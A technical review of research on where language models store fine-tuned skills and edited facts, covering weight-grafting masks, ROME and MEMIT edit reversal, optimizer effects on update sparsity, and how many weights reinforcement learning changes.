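- **By the size of the change.** Setting the 30% of weights that changed most to zero reversed over 90% of edits in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2.
- **By the size of the edited weight.** This took about 40% of the weights in GPT-2 XL and 50% in LLaMA-3.2. Zeroing was far more effective than restoring.
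- **By column.** Selecting whole columns, by their size or by the strength of the activations, required 90–100% of the weights to reverse 90% of edits.

Zeroing the largest weights gave better results, which suggests that disabling much of the layer can reverse an edit even when the removed weights contain little of it. The learned mask needs far fewer weights than any of these rules to reverse an edit, but that doesn't necessarily mean it shows accurately where the edit is stored.

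The experiments include no random control mask. A rough calculation suggests that a random mask selecting 10% of the weights would reverse few ROME edits. An edit's effect on an output is a sum over many weights, so removing a random tenth of them would leave nine tenths of the effect on average. A random mask would be more informative about side effects, because removing any tenth of a layer's weights might raise perplexity.

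### Do edits work by capturing attention?

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts each addition into its effect on a particular word's score. In GPT-2 XL, the neurons in the edited layer originally contributed 0.13 to the answer's score, and ROME raised this to 4.55. The contributions of attention heads in later layers then rose sharply, while those of later neurons changed much less.

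LLaMA-3.2 had a smaller increase at the edited layer and a sharp rise in attention contributions in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced similar patterns in both models, and the masks largely removed the peaks. The researchers call this effect overattention, meaning that later heads attend too strongly to the edited signal and so prevent the original fact from reaching the output.

The same measurements have a simpler explanation. An attention head passes on information from another position, multiplied by how strongly it attends to that position. If the edited layer produces a signal 35 times as strong, a head can pass on much more of it without attending any more strongly. The logit lens measures only the product of signal and attention strength. Removing the signal at its source would lower the head's contribution under either explanation. Running the edited model with the original model's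 attention strengths would distinguish the two explanations. If the edit still worked, overattention would not be necessary for it.

The results for LLaMA-3.2 are also harder to interpret because the measured probabilities are tiny. They averaged about 0.00002 for original answers in the original model and 0.0002 for new answers in the edited model. At probabilities this low, the model would rarely produce the measured token.

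In another experiment, the researchers kept the mask active while ROME made new edits. ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across relations. The researchers conclude that editing needs the masked weights, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. ROME also calculates its change with a fixed formula that is not designed to work around missing weights, so a method that trained the other 90% of the matrix directly might succeed more often. The experiment had no random control mask, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from these particular weights and how much from disabling a tenth of the matrix.

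### Suppressed or overwritten?

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact instead of overwriting it. The best evidence is that the mask also works on edits it was not trained on. It can hardly contain the answers to those, so if the original answer returns, the information must still have been in the edited model.

The original answer may have been stored outside the edited matrix, however. ROME changes only one matrix, so if several layers store the same fact, the original answer can return even if the edited matrix has lost its own part. In the experiment with whole columns, if setting 90–100% of them to zero reverses most edits, the model can retrieve the original answers almost entirely without the edited matrix. If the edits are reversed only when the columns are restored to their pre-edit values, the result is weak evidence about where the answers are stored,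 because restoring every column recreates the original model.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tested suppression without training a mask. Two of them also worked on the shared mask, so the group is not entirely independent. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered from strongest to weakest. ROME adds a strong rank-one matrix, so dropping the first few terms might remove the edit and leave most of the original matrix.

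In GPT-2 XL, the strongest term pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means an identical direction. Dropping this one term brought back the original model's next token in 87% of cases. Other models required more terms. The table gives the results for 310 ROME edits, and its last column is what remains after subtracting the two before it:

| Model | Original token, 1 term dropped | Original token, 15 dropped | New answer, 15 dropped | Neither, 15 dropped |
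|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 32% | 79% | 2% | 19% |
| LLaMA-3 (8 billion) | 5% | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7 billion) | 32% | 63% | 25% | 13% |

This method uses neither the original weights nor any information about the edited fact, so it cannot have put the original answers back. Its results therefore support the view that the edits suppressed the original facts in most cases. The cases in the last column are ambiguous, because the edit may have destroyed some of those facts, or dropping 15 terms may have removed parts of the original matrix that the model needed for them.

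Holmov and colleagues also argue that suppression explains why edits fail to affect related facts. If an edit makes Lyon the capital of France, the model should also change its answers to other questions that depend on the capital, but existing methods often fail to achieve this. This failure does not favour suppression over overwriting, because overwriting one stored association would not automatically change others stored elsewhere.

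Later fine-tuning also erodes edited facts more than pretrained ones, according to *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025). Leaving the edited layer and nearby layers out of the fine-tuning helps preserve the edits. The retention of pretrained facts depends less on which layers are fine-tuned. The paper suggests that an edit is stored mainly in the layer it modified, while a pretrained fact is spread over several. If so, the original fact could still reach the output through other layers once the edit is gone, which is consistent with the edit having suppressed the fact in the model as a whole rather than erased it.

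The shared mask has been tested only on ROME and MEMIT, not on AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to protect existing knowledge, or on MEND and MALMEN, which train a second network to calculate the changes. Youssef and colleagues report that their own reversal method extends to MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Suppression may therefore be common to several editing methods, but that would not show that they all depend on the same weights.

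### Where do fine-tuned facts enter the computation?

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so comparing the weights before and after narrows the search much less than it does for ROME. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use dynamic weight grafting to test which matrices supply a new fact, and at which point in the sentence. They choose what to graft by hand rather than learning a mask over individual weights, so their results locate a fact only to whole matrices.

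A language model processes a sentence one token at a time, and dynamic weight grafting can use different weights for each token. For a matrix c and a token at position t, the rule is

θ_c(t) = θ_c,fine-tuned if γ_c(t) = 1, and θ_c,pretrained if γ_c(t) = 0.

For example, the researchers can use the fine-tuned weights for "Brad Pitt" and the pretrained weights for the rest of "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". Later tokens can still use what the fine-tuned weights computed for the name. Switching weights lets the model keep using information from earlier layers, which replacing activations can delete.

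Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters on roughly 1,000 invented facts about which actors starred together. Each fact appeared in ten wordings, five like short articles and five mostly like questions and answers. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

They found two routes by which a new fact reaches the answer. In enrichment, the model adds information about the co-star while it processes the first actor's name. In recall, it retrieves the co-star at the last token, just before answering. Using the fine-tuned weights at both points restored all or nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy in every model. Using them everywhere except at these two points restored almost none of it.

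One route was sometimes enough. Recall alone reached 53% in Gemma, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model, and enrichment alone reached 28% in GPT-2 XL. For facts that either route can supply, the model resembles the network with two redundant paths, but other facts need both routes. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, grafting everywhere except at the first name worked much better than grafting only at the last token, so the words in between can also contribute.

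Models trained on "A starred with B" often fail to answer when B comes first. The researchers used this failure to find out which matrices perform recall. They fine-tuned one model on a single order and another on both, so both learned the task but only the second could answer when the order was reversed. They then grafted parts of the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the missing ability came from the neurons and the attention heads' output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. The output matrices write the heads' results to the residual stream. Without them, accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3.

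In a further experiment, they combined a pretrained model with parts of two fine-tuned models, one that had learned the task with other actors and one that had learned the tested facts. They took the attention matrices at the first name and the last token from the model trained on other actors, and the neurons and output matrices at the last token from the model trained on the tested facts. This reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama 3, although the weights used at the first name had never been trained on those facts. The fact therefore did not have to enter at the name, but the attention learned for the task helped to retrieve it later.

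The strength of the separate routes depends on the training. They were weaker when training used a lower learning rate and additional ordinary text, and when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films. They also look stronger under the five-token criterion than they would if only the most probable token counted. The finding for both routes combined is more dependable.

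ROME resembles enrichment because it changes the value that the model retrieves for a subject before later layers produce the answer. Fine-tuning can also teach the model to recall the fact at the last token. So even when a mask reverses ROME edits in one middle layer, there is no reason to expect that masking the same weights would remove a fine-tuned fact.

*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) shows that the same kind of fact can depend much more heavily on a shared set of weights under one training schedule than under another. It compares training on biographies and questions at the same time (mixed training) with training on them in separate stages (two-stage training). Instead of learning a mask, the paper uses gradients to identify weights that both kinds of example strongly influence. In a Llama model, removing these shared weights lowered accuracy on questions from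 74.7% to 8.7% after mixed training, but only from 35.9% to 29.2% after two-stage training. The shared set was 1.2 times as large after mixed training, a small difference compared with the difference in lost accuracy.

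## Which fine-tuned weights carry a new skill?

A skill, such as telling a favourable film review from a hostile one, has to work on inputs the model has never seen, so it can't be found by looking for a stored answer. Fine-tuning also need not put it in any particular layer. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore searched all the weights that fine-tuning had changed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model that predicts missing words, on 13 tasks, one at a time. Most of the tasks come from GLUE, a standard set of language tests.

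The researchers usually used prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns a task into filling in a blank. For example, they might follow a film review with "It was" and a blank, then train the model to fill the blank with "great" or "terrible". They kept the embeddings and the output layer at their pretrained values, leaving about 85 million weights to train. Grafting worked equally well when they trained a new output layer for each task instead.

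### Searching for the graft

With u for the weight update, the grafting formula becomes

θ_graft = θ_pretrained + m ⊙ u.

The objective is to find the mask with at most s ones that gives this model the lowest loss on the task. Panigrahi and colleagues start from a mask m₀ of the weights that moved most during fine-tuning and let training add or delete entries:

m = m₀ ⊙ (1 − σ(l)) + (1 − m₀) ⊙ σ(l).

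Here the mask logit l controls whether to reverse an entry of the starting mask m₀. If σ(l) = 0.01, a weight in the starting mask has a mask value of 0.99 and any other weight has 0.01. If σ(l) = 0.99, these two values are swapped. All logits start so low that the mask m almost equals m₀, and training stops after 100 steps.

For the main results, m₀ contains 0.001% of the weights, or about 850, and the final mask contains at most 0.01%, or fewer than 8,500. Training can therefore add far more weights than it starts with. Apart from its sign, the gradient for one logit is

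(∂L/∂θ) · u · σ(l)(1 − σ(l)).

Both u and the last factor are tiny, which probably explains why the researchers used a learning rate of 10 million. Because u is a factor, weights that moved far also get larger gradients, so the search favours them even if they were not in the starting mask.

For example, suppose four weights feed one output, which classifies a review as favourable if the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight, is above zero. A favourable review produces the inputs (0, 3, 1, 1). Fine-tuning changed the first weight most, but only because of a few unusual training reviews, and that weight's input is 0 for this review.

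| Model | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| pretrained | (0.20, −0.50, 0.10, 0.40) | −1.00 |
| fine-tuned | (0.70, −0.10, 0.08, 0.40) | 0.18 |
| graft with the starting mask (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.70, −0.50, 0.10, 0.40) | −1.00 |
| graft with the trained mask (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.20, −0.10, 0.10, 0.40) | 0.20 |
| keep test with the trained mask | (0, −0.10, 0, 0) | −0.30 |

The starting mask changes nothing for this review. Training removes the first weight from the mask and adds the second, and the graft then gives the right answer. The same mask fails the keep test because the second weight is still negative. The sum is positive only when it includes the third and fourth weights, which fine-tuning hardly changed.

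### How much of the skill returns

With 4,096 training examples per class, grafts of at most 0.01% of the weights recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on all 12 tasks. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on tasks with one sentence and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks that compare two. The table shows four of the tasks and includes two other ways of choosing 0.01% of the weights: a Fisher mask, which selects the weights that most strongly affect the pretrained model's output probabilities, and a random mask as a control.

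| Task | Fine-tuned | Learned graft | Fisher graft | Random graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review favourable? | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AG News: what is an article about? | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI: does a text answer a question? | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

The QQP figures are F1 scores, which penalize both missed matches and false ones. The other figures are percentage accuracies.

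Recovering 95% of the accuracy is a lenient criterion, because the pretrained model can already partly do some tasks. A random graft of this size should hardly change the model, so its score is a reasonable estimate of the score before fine-tuning. Measured from that baseline, the learned graft recovers the whole gain from fine-tuning on SST-2, 94% on AG News, 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP. The choice of weights matters, because random grafts with a hundred times as many weights still score only 50.7% on QNLI.

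The graft also behaves somewhat differently from the fine-tuned model. On QNLI, the two models agree on 88.9% of the examples. Each example has only two possible answers, so exactly one model is wrong on each of the other 11.1%. The models' accuracies imply that the graft is wrong and the fine-tuned model is right on 7.2% of all examples, and the reverse is true for 3.9%.

With only 64 examples per class, the grafts for three of the 13 tasks fell short of 95%. The largest drop was from 93.1% to 86.8% on TREC, a task that involves sorting questions by type. With 50,000 examples per class, the researchers used grafts of 0.03%, three times the share for about twelve times the data. They suggest that each task may have its own intrinsic complexity, which does not grow in proportion to the training set. However, they also trained these masks for ten times as many passes through the data, and training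 length affects mask size. Grafts for GPT-2 small needed 0.05% of the weights.

### Other ways to choose the weights

The simplest alternative to training a mask is to graft the weights that changed most during fine-tuning. This works much less well than the learned mask when only a small share of the weights is grafted. He, Hu and colleagues (2024) found the same in *Localize-and-Stitch* when they combined several fine-tuned models into one. For the best results, they needed 5–10% of the weights when they chose them by size of change alone, compared with about 1% when they trained a mask.

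He et al. trained an ordinary logit for each weight, with a penalty on the sum of σ(l), and needed only 64 examples per task. Their 1% grafts kept 99% of RoBERTa-base's fine-tuned performance, averaging 80.4% over 12 tasks compared with 81.1% for the full fine-tuned models. Masks trained by the earlier method averaged 80.1%, so the choice of training method made little difference on these tasks.

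Fisher masks do better than random ones but much worse than learned ones, except on SST-2. With 0.01% of the weights selected, their IoU with the learned masks was between 8% and 11%. That is more than a thousand times the IoU of about 0.005% expected from two random masks of this size, though Panigrahi and colleagues call the overlap minimal. The pretrained model gives some indication of which weights will carry the skill, but not enough to choose a good graft in advance.

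The skill might also be in the biases, the numbers that neurons add to their sums. BitFit fine-tunes only the biases, which make up about 0.1% of the parameters, ten times as many as a graft. It reaches 87.8% on QNLI, almost the same as full fine-tuning. But grafting only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model gives poor results. The biases can therefore learn the skill when nothing else is allowed to change, but ordinary fine-tuning does not store it in them. Successfully training a small set of weights is thus no evidence that an ordinary fine-tuned model relies on that set.

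The keep test, by contrast, fails even when 90% of the weights are selected. A graft contains only a small adjustment to the pretrained weights, and the model still needs those weights to recognize words, relate them and produce an answer.

The failure at 90% may also depend on which tenth of the weights is set to zero. A mask that favours weights with large updates could remove weights that fine-tuning barely changed but that the pretrained model relies on heavily. Mozaffari and colleagues removed half or more of the weights from larger language models, and the models kept much of their ability, so a language model does not always need nine tenths of its weights.

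### Which parts of the network

For most tasks, the selected weights are concentrated in the middle layers. They are mainly in the attention heads' value matrices (which determine what information a head passes on), the first of the two matrices in each block of neurons, and the LayerNorm parameters (which rescale and shift the numbers passing through a layer).

He and colleagues report that their masks lie predominantly in the LayerNorm parameters. But RoBERTa-base has only about 37,000 of these in its layers, and a 1% mask selects at least 850,000 weights, so LayerNorm parameters can make up at most about 4% of the mask. The finding makes sense if it means that the masks select a much larger fraction of the LayerNorm parameters than of other weights.

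### Confidence that matches accuracy

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

where bin b contains n_b of the n predictions. Suppose that 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 95%, but only 85% of them are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70%, and 65% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

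Grafting lowered the average ECE from 13.2 to 3.6 on two-sentence tasks and from 7.5 to 2.5 on single-sentence tasks, probably because it reduces overfitting. The fine-tuned model gets all its QNLI training examples right but only 88% of the test examples. Once every training answer is right, further training can still lower the loss by making the model more confident. Panigrahi and colleagues found that a graft of about 5,000 weights cannot fit the training set perfectly, and its training and test accuracy differ by only about one percentage point.

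They also derive a theoretical limit on overfitting when only a small set of weights is trainable. With probability at least 1 − δ, overfitting adds no more to the test loss than

2 · √((s · log q + log N + log(1/δ)) / n).

Here s is the number of trainable weights, q is the number of values each can take, N is the number of different regions the search might return, and n is the number of training examples. The limit is lower for smaller grafts, but it is too loose to explain the result. For 5,000 weights stored at 32 bits and the 8,192 training examples for QNLI, the first term alone is about 7.4, while the loss in this derivation cannot exceed 1.

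Training only a small number of weights does not guarantee good calibration. Averaged over the four tasks in the table above, the ECE was 2.7 for grafts of 0.05% and 7.3 for LoRA with the same number of parameters. But the researchers trained LoRA with AdamW and the grafted models with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), so the optimizer may account for some of the difference. When they reset the model and trained only the weights in the 0.01% region, the average ECE was still low, at 2.8.

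Calibration is also weak evidence for localization, because a model can be well calibrated without having the skill. A random graft on SST-2 had an ECE of 4.7, which is better than the fine-tuned model's 7.4, but its accuracy was only 77.8%.

### Accuracy on a different kind of data

If a graft leaves out changes that fit only the training data, it should also do better on unfamiliar data. To test this, Panigrahi and colleagues took models trained on QNLI, where the input is a question and a possible answer, and applied them to SNLI without further training. The task in SNLI is to judge whether one statement follows from another. They used only pairs in which the second statement follows from or contradicts the first, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

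| Method | Share of weights changed | QNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| full fine-tuning | 100% | 88.0 | 62.1 |
| graft | 1% | 86.5 | 74.8 |
| graft | 0.01% | 84.7 | 80.1 |
| same 0.01% region, retrained | 0.01% | 87.4 | 66.4 |
| BitFit | 0.1% | 87.8 | 57.4 |

The smallest graft lost 3.3 points on QNLI but gained 18 on SNLI. On MNLI, a similar task with more varied texts, accuracy rose less, from 65.7% to 71.8%. A model trained to recognize opinions in news articles improved from 77.6% to 84.6% on film reviews. Grafting brought little or no benefit between similar datasets, such as two collections of film reviews.

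The most informative comparison is with the retrained region, which contains exactly the same weights as the graft but scores almost 14 points lower on SNLI. The graft's better transfer therefore depends on the values its weights acquired while all the other weights could change too, as well as on their positions. Perhaps the other weights absorbed peculiarities of the QNLI data, which the graft then left out. When only the region can change, it would have to absorb those peculiarities itself. The retrained models varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points on SNLI, but the average difference is large.

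Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that grafting captures the "core" skill. But grafting also moves the model closer to its pretrained state, which might help regardless of which weights it keeps. WiSE-FT does this without a mask by taking a weighted average of the pretrained and fine-tuned values for every weight. The best average reached 79.6% on SNLI, compared with 80.0% for the graft, so most of the gain on SNLI is possible without locating anything. The learned mask preserved more of the original skill, with 84.2% accuracy on QNLI compared with 80.5% for WiSE-FT. On another pair of datasets, WiSE-FT was better than grafting.

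### Fine-tuning with AdamW

All the RoBERTa-base grafts described so far come from models fine-tuned with SGD, but most language models are fine-tuned with AdamW. When Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW on SST-2 and QNLI, they could not find a sparse graft that performed well. The AdamW models were about as accurate as the SGD models, so they had learned the skill.

The optimizers' update rules suggest a reason. SGD moves a weight by the learning rate times its gradient. AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If one weight always has a gradient of 0.1 and another always has 0.0001, SGD moves the first weight 1,000 times as far as the second. AdamW moves both by about the same distance, because it divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size.

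For small steps, a weight's effect on the loss is roughly its gradient times the distance it moves. With SGD, the first weight therefore contributes a million times as much as the second; with AdamW, it contributes 1,000 times as much. Suppose there are 10,000 weights of the second kind for each of the first. Grafting only the first kind, about 0.01% of the weights, keeps 99% of the total effect with SGD but only 9% with AdamW. This is a simplification, because real gradients change during training, but it shows how AdamW could spread the same improvement over far more weights.

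*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in much larger models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. In models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, SGD changed 0.01–0.16% of the weights and AdamW changed 8–13%, with similar performance. AdamW appears to change more weights because it uses a separate step size for each one. RMSProp also does this but does not average past gradients, and it changed about 14% of the weights. Adding such averaging to SGD barely affected the share of weights that changed.

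Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that separate step sizes enlarge tiny updates that would otherwise be lost when the computer rounds the weights. Their figures count the weights that changed by more than 0.00001 but don't measure how many of those changes the model needs, so a small graft could still exist within the 8–13%.

For RoBERTa-base, sparse grafts reappeared when Panigrahi and colleagues added an L1 penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

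0.001 · Σ |θ − θ_pretrained|.

This penalty pulls every weight towards its pretrained value with the same strength, however far it has moved. A weight will leave that value only if the task gradient is larger than 0.001. In the example above, the weight with a gradient of 0.1 would still move, but those with a gradient of 0.0001 would not. A model trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once had sparse grafts even without the penalty. The researchers speculate that learning several tasks together encourages localization.

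### Does the location belong to the skill or to the training run?

Even when the pretrained model, task and final accuracy are almost the same, one optimizer leaves a sparse graft that the search can find and the other does not. So we can't say where the skill for judging film reviews is in RoBERTa-base without also saying how the model was fine-tuned. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues more generally that the choice of optimizer affects what kind of solution a network learns, not only how fast it learns.

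Some of the result depends on the task and the pretrained model. Retraining fewer than 8,500 weights gives 87.4% accuracy on QNLI, so a small change to the pretrained model is enough for this skill, whether or not a particular run of full fine-tuning produces one. More than one small change works, since BitFit reaches about the same accuracy by changing only biases, while the learned grafts consist mostly of other weights.

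Alternatively, the AdamW models may contain sparse grafts that the search missed. The search starts from the weights that moved most and gives larger gradients to those that moved further. With AdamW, how far a weight moved is a weaker sign of its importance, so the search is much less well guided. One test would be to take the region found in an SGD model and graft the AdamW model's values for those weights. If this worked, the skill would be in the same place under both optimizers, and AdamW would only make it harder to find.

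Larger grafts may be less sensitive to the optimizer. He et al. fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with SGD, so those results don't show whether this is true. But they also used image classifiers that other researchers had fine-tuned, and a 1% graft kept 98.9% of the classifiers' accuracy on average. If those classifiers were trained with AdamW, as is common, the failure for RoBERTa-base may apply only to much smaller grafts.

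Finally, a small set of weight changes can be sufficient even if its location isn't special. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) reports that deleting 90% or even 99% of the changes at random can leave performance comparable, provided that the remaining changes are multiplied by 10 or 100, respectively. For example, if 1,000 changes each add 0.001 to a score, keeping any ten and multiplying them by 100 still adds 1. The random grafts on RoBERTa-base were not rescaled, so they may have failed partly because the total change was too small, rather than because they contained the wrong weights. A random control mask with rescaled changes would separate these explanations and would be especially useful for models trained with AdamW.

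## Do larger models and newer training methods also rely on few changed weights?

Saying that a skill is "in a few weights" can mean that fine-tuning changed only a few weights, that only a few of the changes matter, or that training a few weights is enough to learn the skill. For example, suppose a model adds up four weights and answers correctly if the sum is above 1. The weights each start at 0.2. If fine-tuning changes them to (0.7, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21), all four have changed but only the first change matters. If it changes them to (0.35, 0.35, 0.2, 0.2), only two have changed, and the model needs both changes. In both cases, training any one of the four weights would have been enough.

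Comparing the weights before and after training is enough to test the first claim. Testing the second requires grafting or undoing part of the weight update, and testing the third requires a new training run with most weights frozen. The grafts on RoBERTa-base supported the second claim. The evidence from larger models mostly concerns the first and third.

### How many weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten published models before and after reinforcement learning, covering seven algorithms. Some, such as PPO and GRPO, score answers that the model generates during training, while others, such as DPO, learn from a fixed set of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning changed roughly 5–30% of the weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained for over 8,000 steps, it changed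 14%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, changed 85–94%.

These shares are far larger than those of the RoBERTa grafts. DPO training changed about 1.5 billion weights (18.6%) in an 8-billion-parameter model, whereas the grafts contained fewer than 8,500. The changes were also spread evenly across nearly all layers and matrices; only the LayerNorm parameters stayed almost unchanged.

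The share of weights that changed depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which leaves out real changes to very small weights. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the share rose from 19% to 48% in one PPO model and from 4% to 28% in a model trained with another algorithm, KTO. Across the 12 models in this comparison, the share at this tolerance ranged from 12% to 50%.

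Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, instead counted every weight whose stored value had changed. These are some of their results:

| Starting model | Training | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | supervised, maths | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO, maths | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | supervised, maths and code | 99.4% |
| the resulting 8B model | GRPO, maths and code | 30.5% |
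| DS-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, maths | 46.2% |
| DS-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement++, mixed tasks | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO, maths | 8.3% |

The two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base are the most useful comparison because they started from the same weights and reached similar performance in maths. Reinforcement learning therefore changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning in these models, but the share it changes is not always small.

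Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that few weights change when the training data resembles what the model would already produce, so the type of training may not be the main reason. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had generated itself changed only about 9% of the weights, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own changed over 90%. Removing a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour made little difference, with 31.2% of the weights changing without it and 30.2% with it.

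The learning rate could also explain some of the difference. Reinforcement learning typically uses a lower rate than supervised fine-tuning, because larger steps can make training unstable. Running both at the same rate on the same answers would show how much of the difference remains.

### Updates too small to register

Most of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. After 1, the next number it can store is about 1.0078. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of around 0.000003, and the Adam optimizer moves a weight by roughly that much in one step. Such a step would raise a weight from 1 to 1.000003, which rounds back to 1. The weight would need about 1,300 steps in the same direction to pass the midpoint and round up to the next value. For a weight of 0.001, the available values are only about 0.0000076 apart, so two steps can be enough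 to change it.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After one step, about 99% of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero. The sizes of the weights alone were enough to predict that 95–98% would stay the same.

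This casts doubt on the claim by Mukherjee and colleagues that about 70% of the weights in one model were untouched throughout training. Many of those weights may have received updates that never became large enough to change their rounded values. Rounding may also explain why LayerNorm parameters hardly changed, since many of them are close to 1.

The model computes with the rounded weights, so an update that does not change a weight's rounded value cannot affect the model's answers at that point. The unchanged values are therefore more than a measurement error. But training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights at 32 bits, where small updates add up and can eventually change the rounded value.

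Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that rounding alone can't explain which weights change. In one set-up, the model received 1,280 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. A weight of 0.02, a common size in language models, needs a net change of about 0.00006 before its rounded value changes, or about 60 steps in the same direction. If the weight still has its original value after 1,280 updates, most of them probably cancelled out or were unusually small.

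When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), who found that storing weights at 32 bits had a similar effect but did not improve performance. The share of changed weights therefore depends partly on the learning rate and the number format.

### Do different runs change the same weights?

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared which weights changed in pairs of training runs from the same starting model. If the second run changed a random sample of weights, it would be expected to change the same share of the first run's changed weights as of all weights. The table gives this chance value in brackets. The last column is calculated from the reported overlaps.

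| Difference between runs | Weights changed in runs 1 and 2 | Run 1's weights also changed in run 2 | Run 2's weights also changed in run 1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) | 0.43 (0.22) |
| training data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) | 0.24 (0.12) |
| seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) | 0.27 (0.09) |

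The overlap is well above chance in every comparison, even when the seed, data and algorithm all differ. Zhu and colleagues also found above-chance overlap among five runs from DS-Qwen-1.5B. The average IoU for the matrices of one layer was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

However, a uniformly random set may be too weak a baseline, because small weights register changes more easily and are the same weights in every run. Suppose that 66% of the smaller half of the weights change in each run and 7% of the larger half, with the choice within each half completely random. About 37% of all weights then change, and two runs overlap by

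(0.66² + 0.07²) / (0.66 + 0.07) ≈ 60%.

This is the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found between two seeds. The percentages for the two halves are invented, but the example shows that weight size alone could produce such an overlap, even if the changed weights had no special role in the skill. A control mask of randomly chosen weights, similar in size to the changed ones, would test this.

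Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes small weights more often than chance would predict. The changes also formed stripes along the rows or columns of a matrix, which they attribute to the structure of the pretrained model. To test this, they rewrote the weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing the function those layers computed. After training, the overlap between the positions of the changed weights and those from an ordinary run fell to chance in the two rewritten layers but stayed high in the others.

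The test supports the view that the pretrained weights influence where changes appear. But rewriting the layers also changed which weights were small, so rounding could also explain the result. Under either explanation, where the changes appear depends on how the layer's weights are arranged as well as on what the layer computes.

Two training runs can also change the same weights in largely unrelated ways. For example, the updates (0.01, 0.01, 0, 0) and (0.01, −0.01, 0, 0) affect the same two weights, so their IoU is 1, but their cosine similarity is 0 because they move the first weight in the same direction and the second in opposite directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two models trained with reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal in each layer, with cosine similarity close to 0.

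### Is it enough to train the changed weights?

After a full training run, Mukherjee and colleagues selected the weights that had changed, reset the model and trained only those weights on the same data with the same settings. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an algorithm that also scores intermediate steps in an answer. The selected weights were enough to learn from this data. With DPO, training only these weights gave an average accuracy of 41.9% on five tests, compared with 40.3% when all weights were trainable. With PRIME, accuracy on maths problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%.

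The researchers also report that the new models were nearly identical to the fully trained ones, with 94.0% of the weights agreeing to within 0.00001 for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. But the frozen weights were bound to agree, because they were chosen for having barely changed in the full run. If the PRIME run changed 23% of the weights, like the published PRIME model, the other 77% would agree automatically, and only about (90.5 − 77)/23, or 59%, of the weights that could move ended up at nearly the same value.

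With a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights in the two trained models matched. But the learning rate was 0.0000005, so a weight would have to move in the same direction for about 200 steps to change by that much. Many weights in the starting model may also be within 0.0001 of their final values, and we would need to know how many are to judge how similar the two trained models are.

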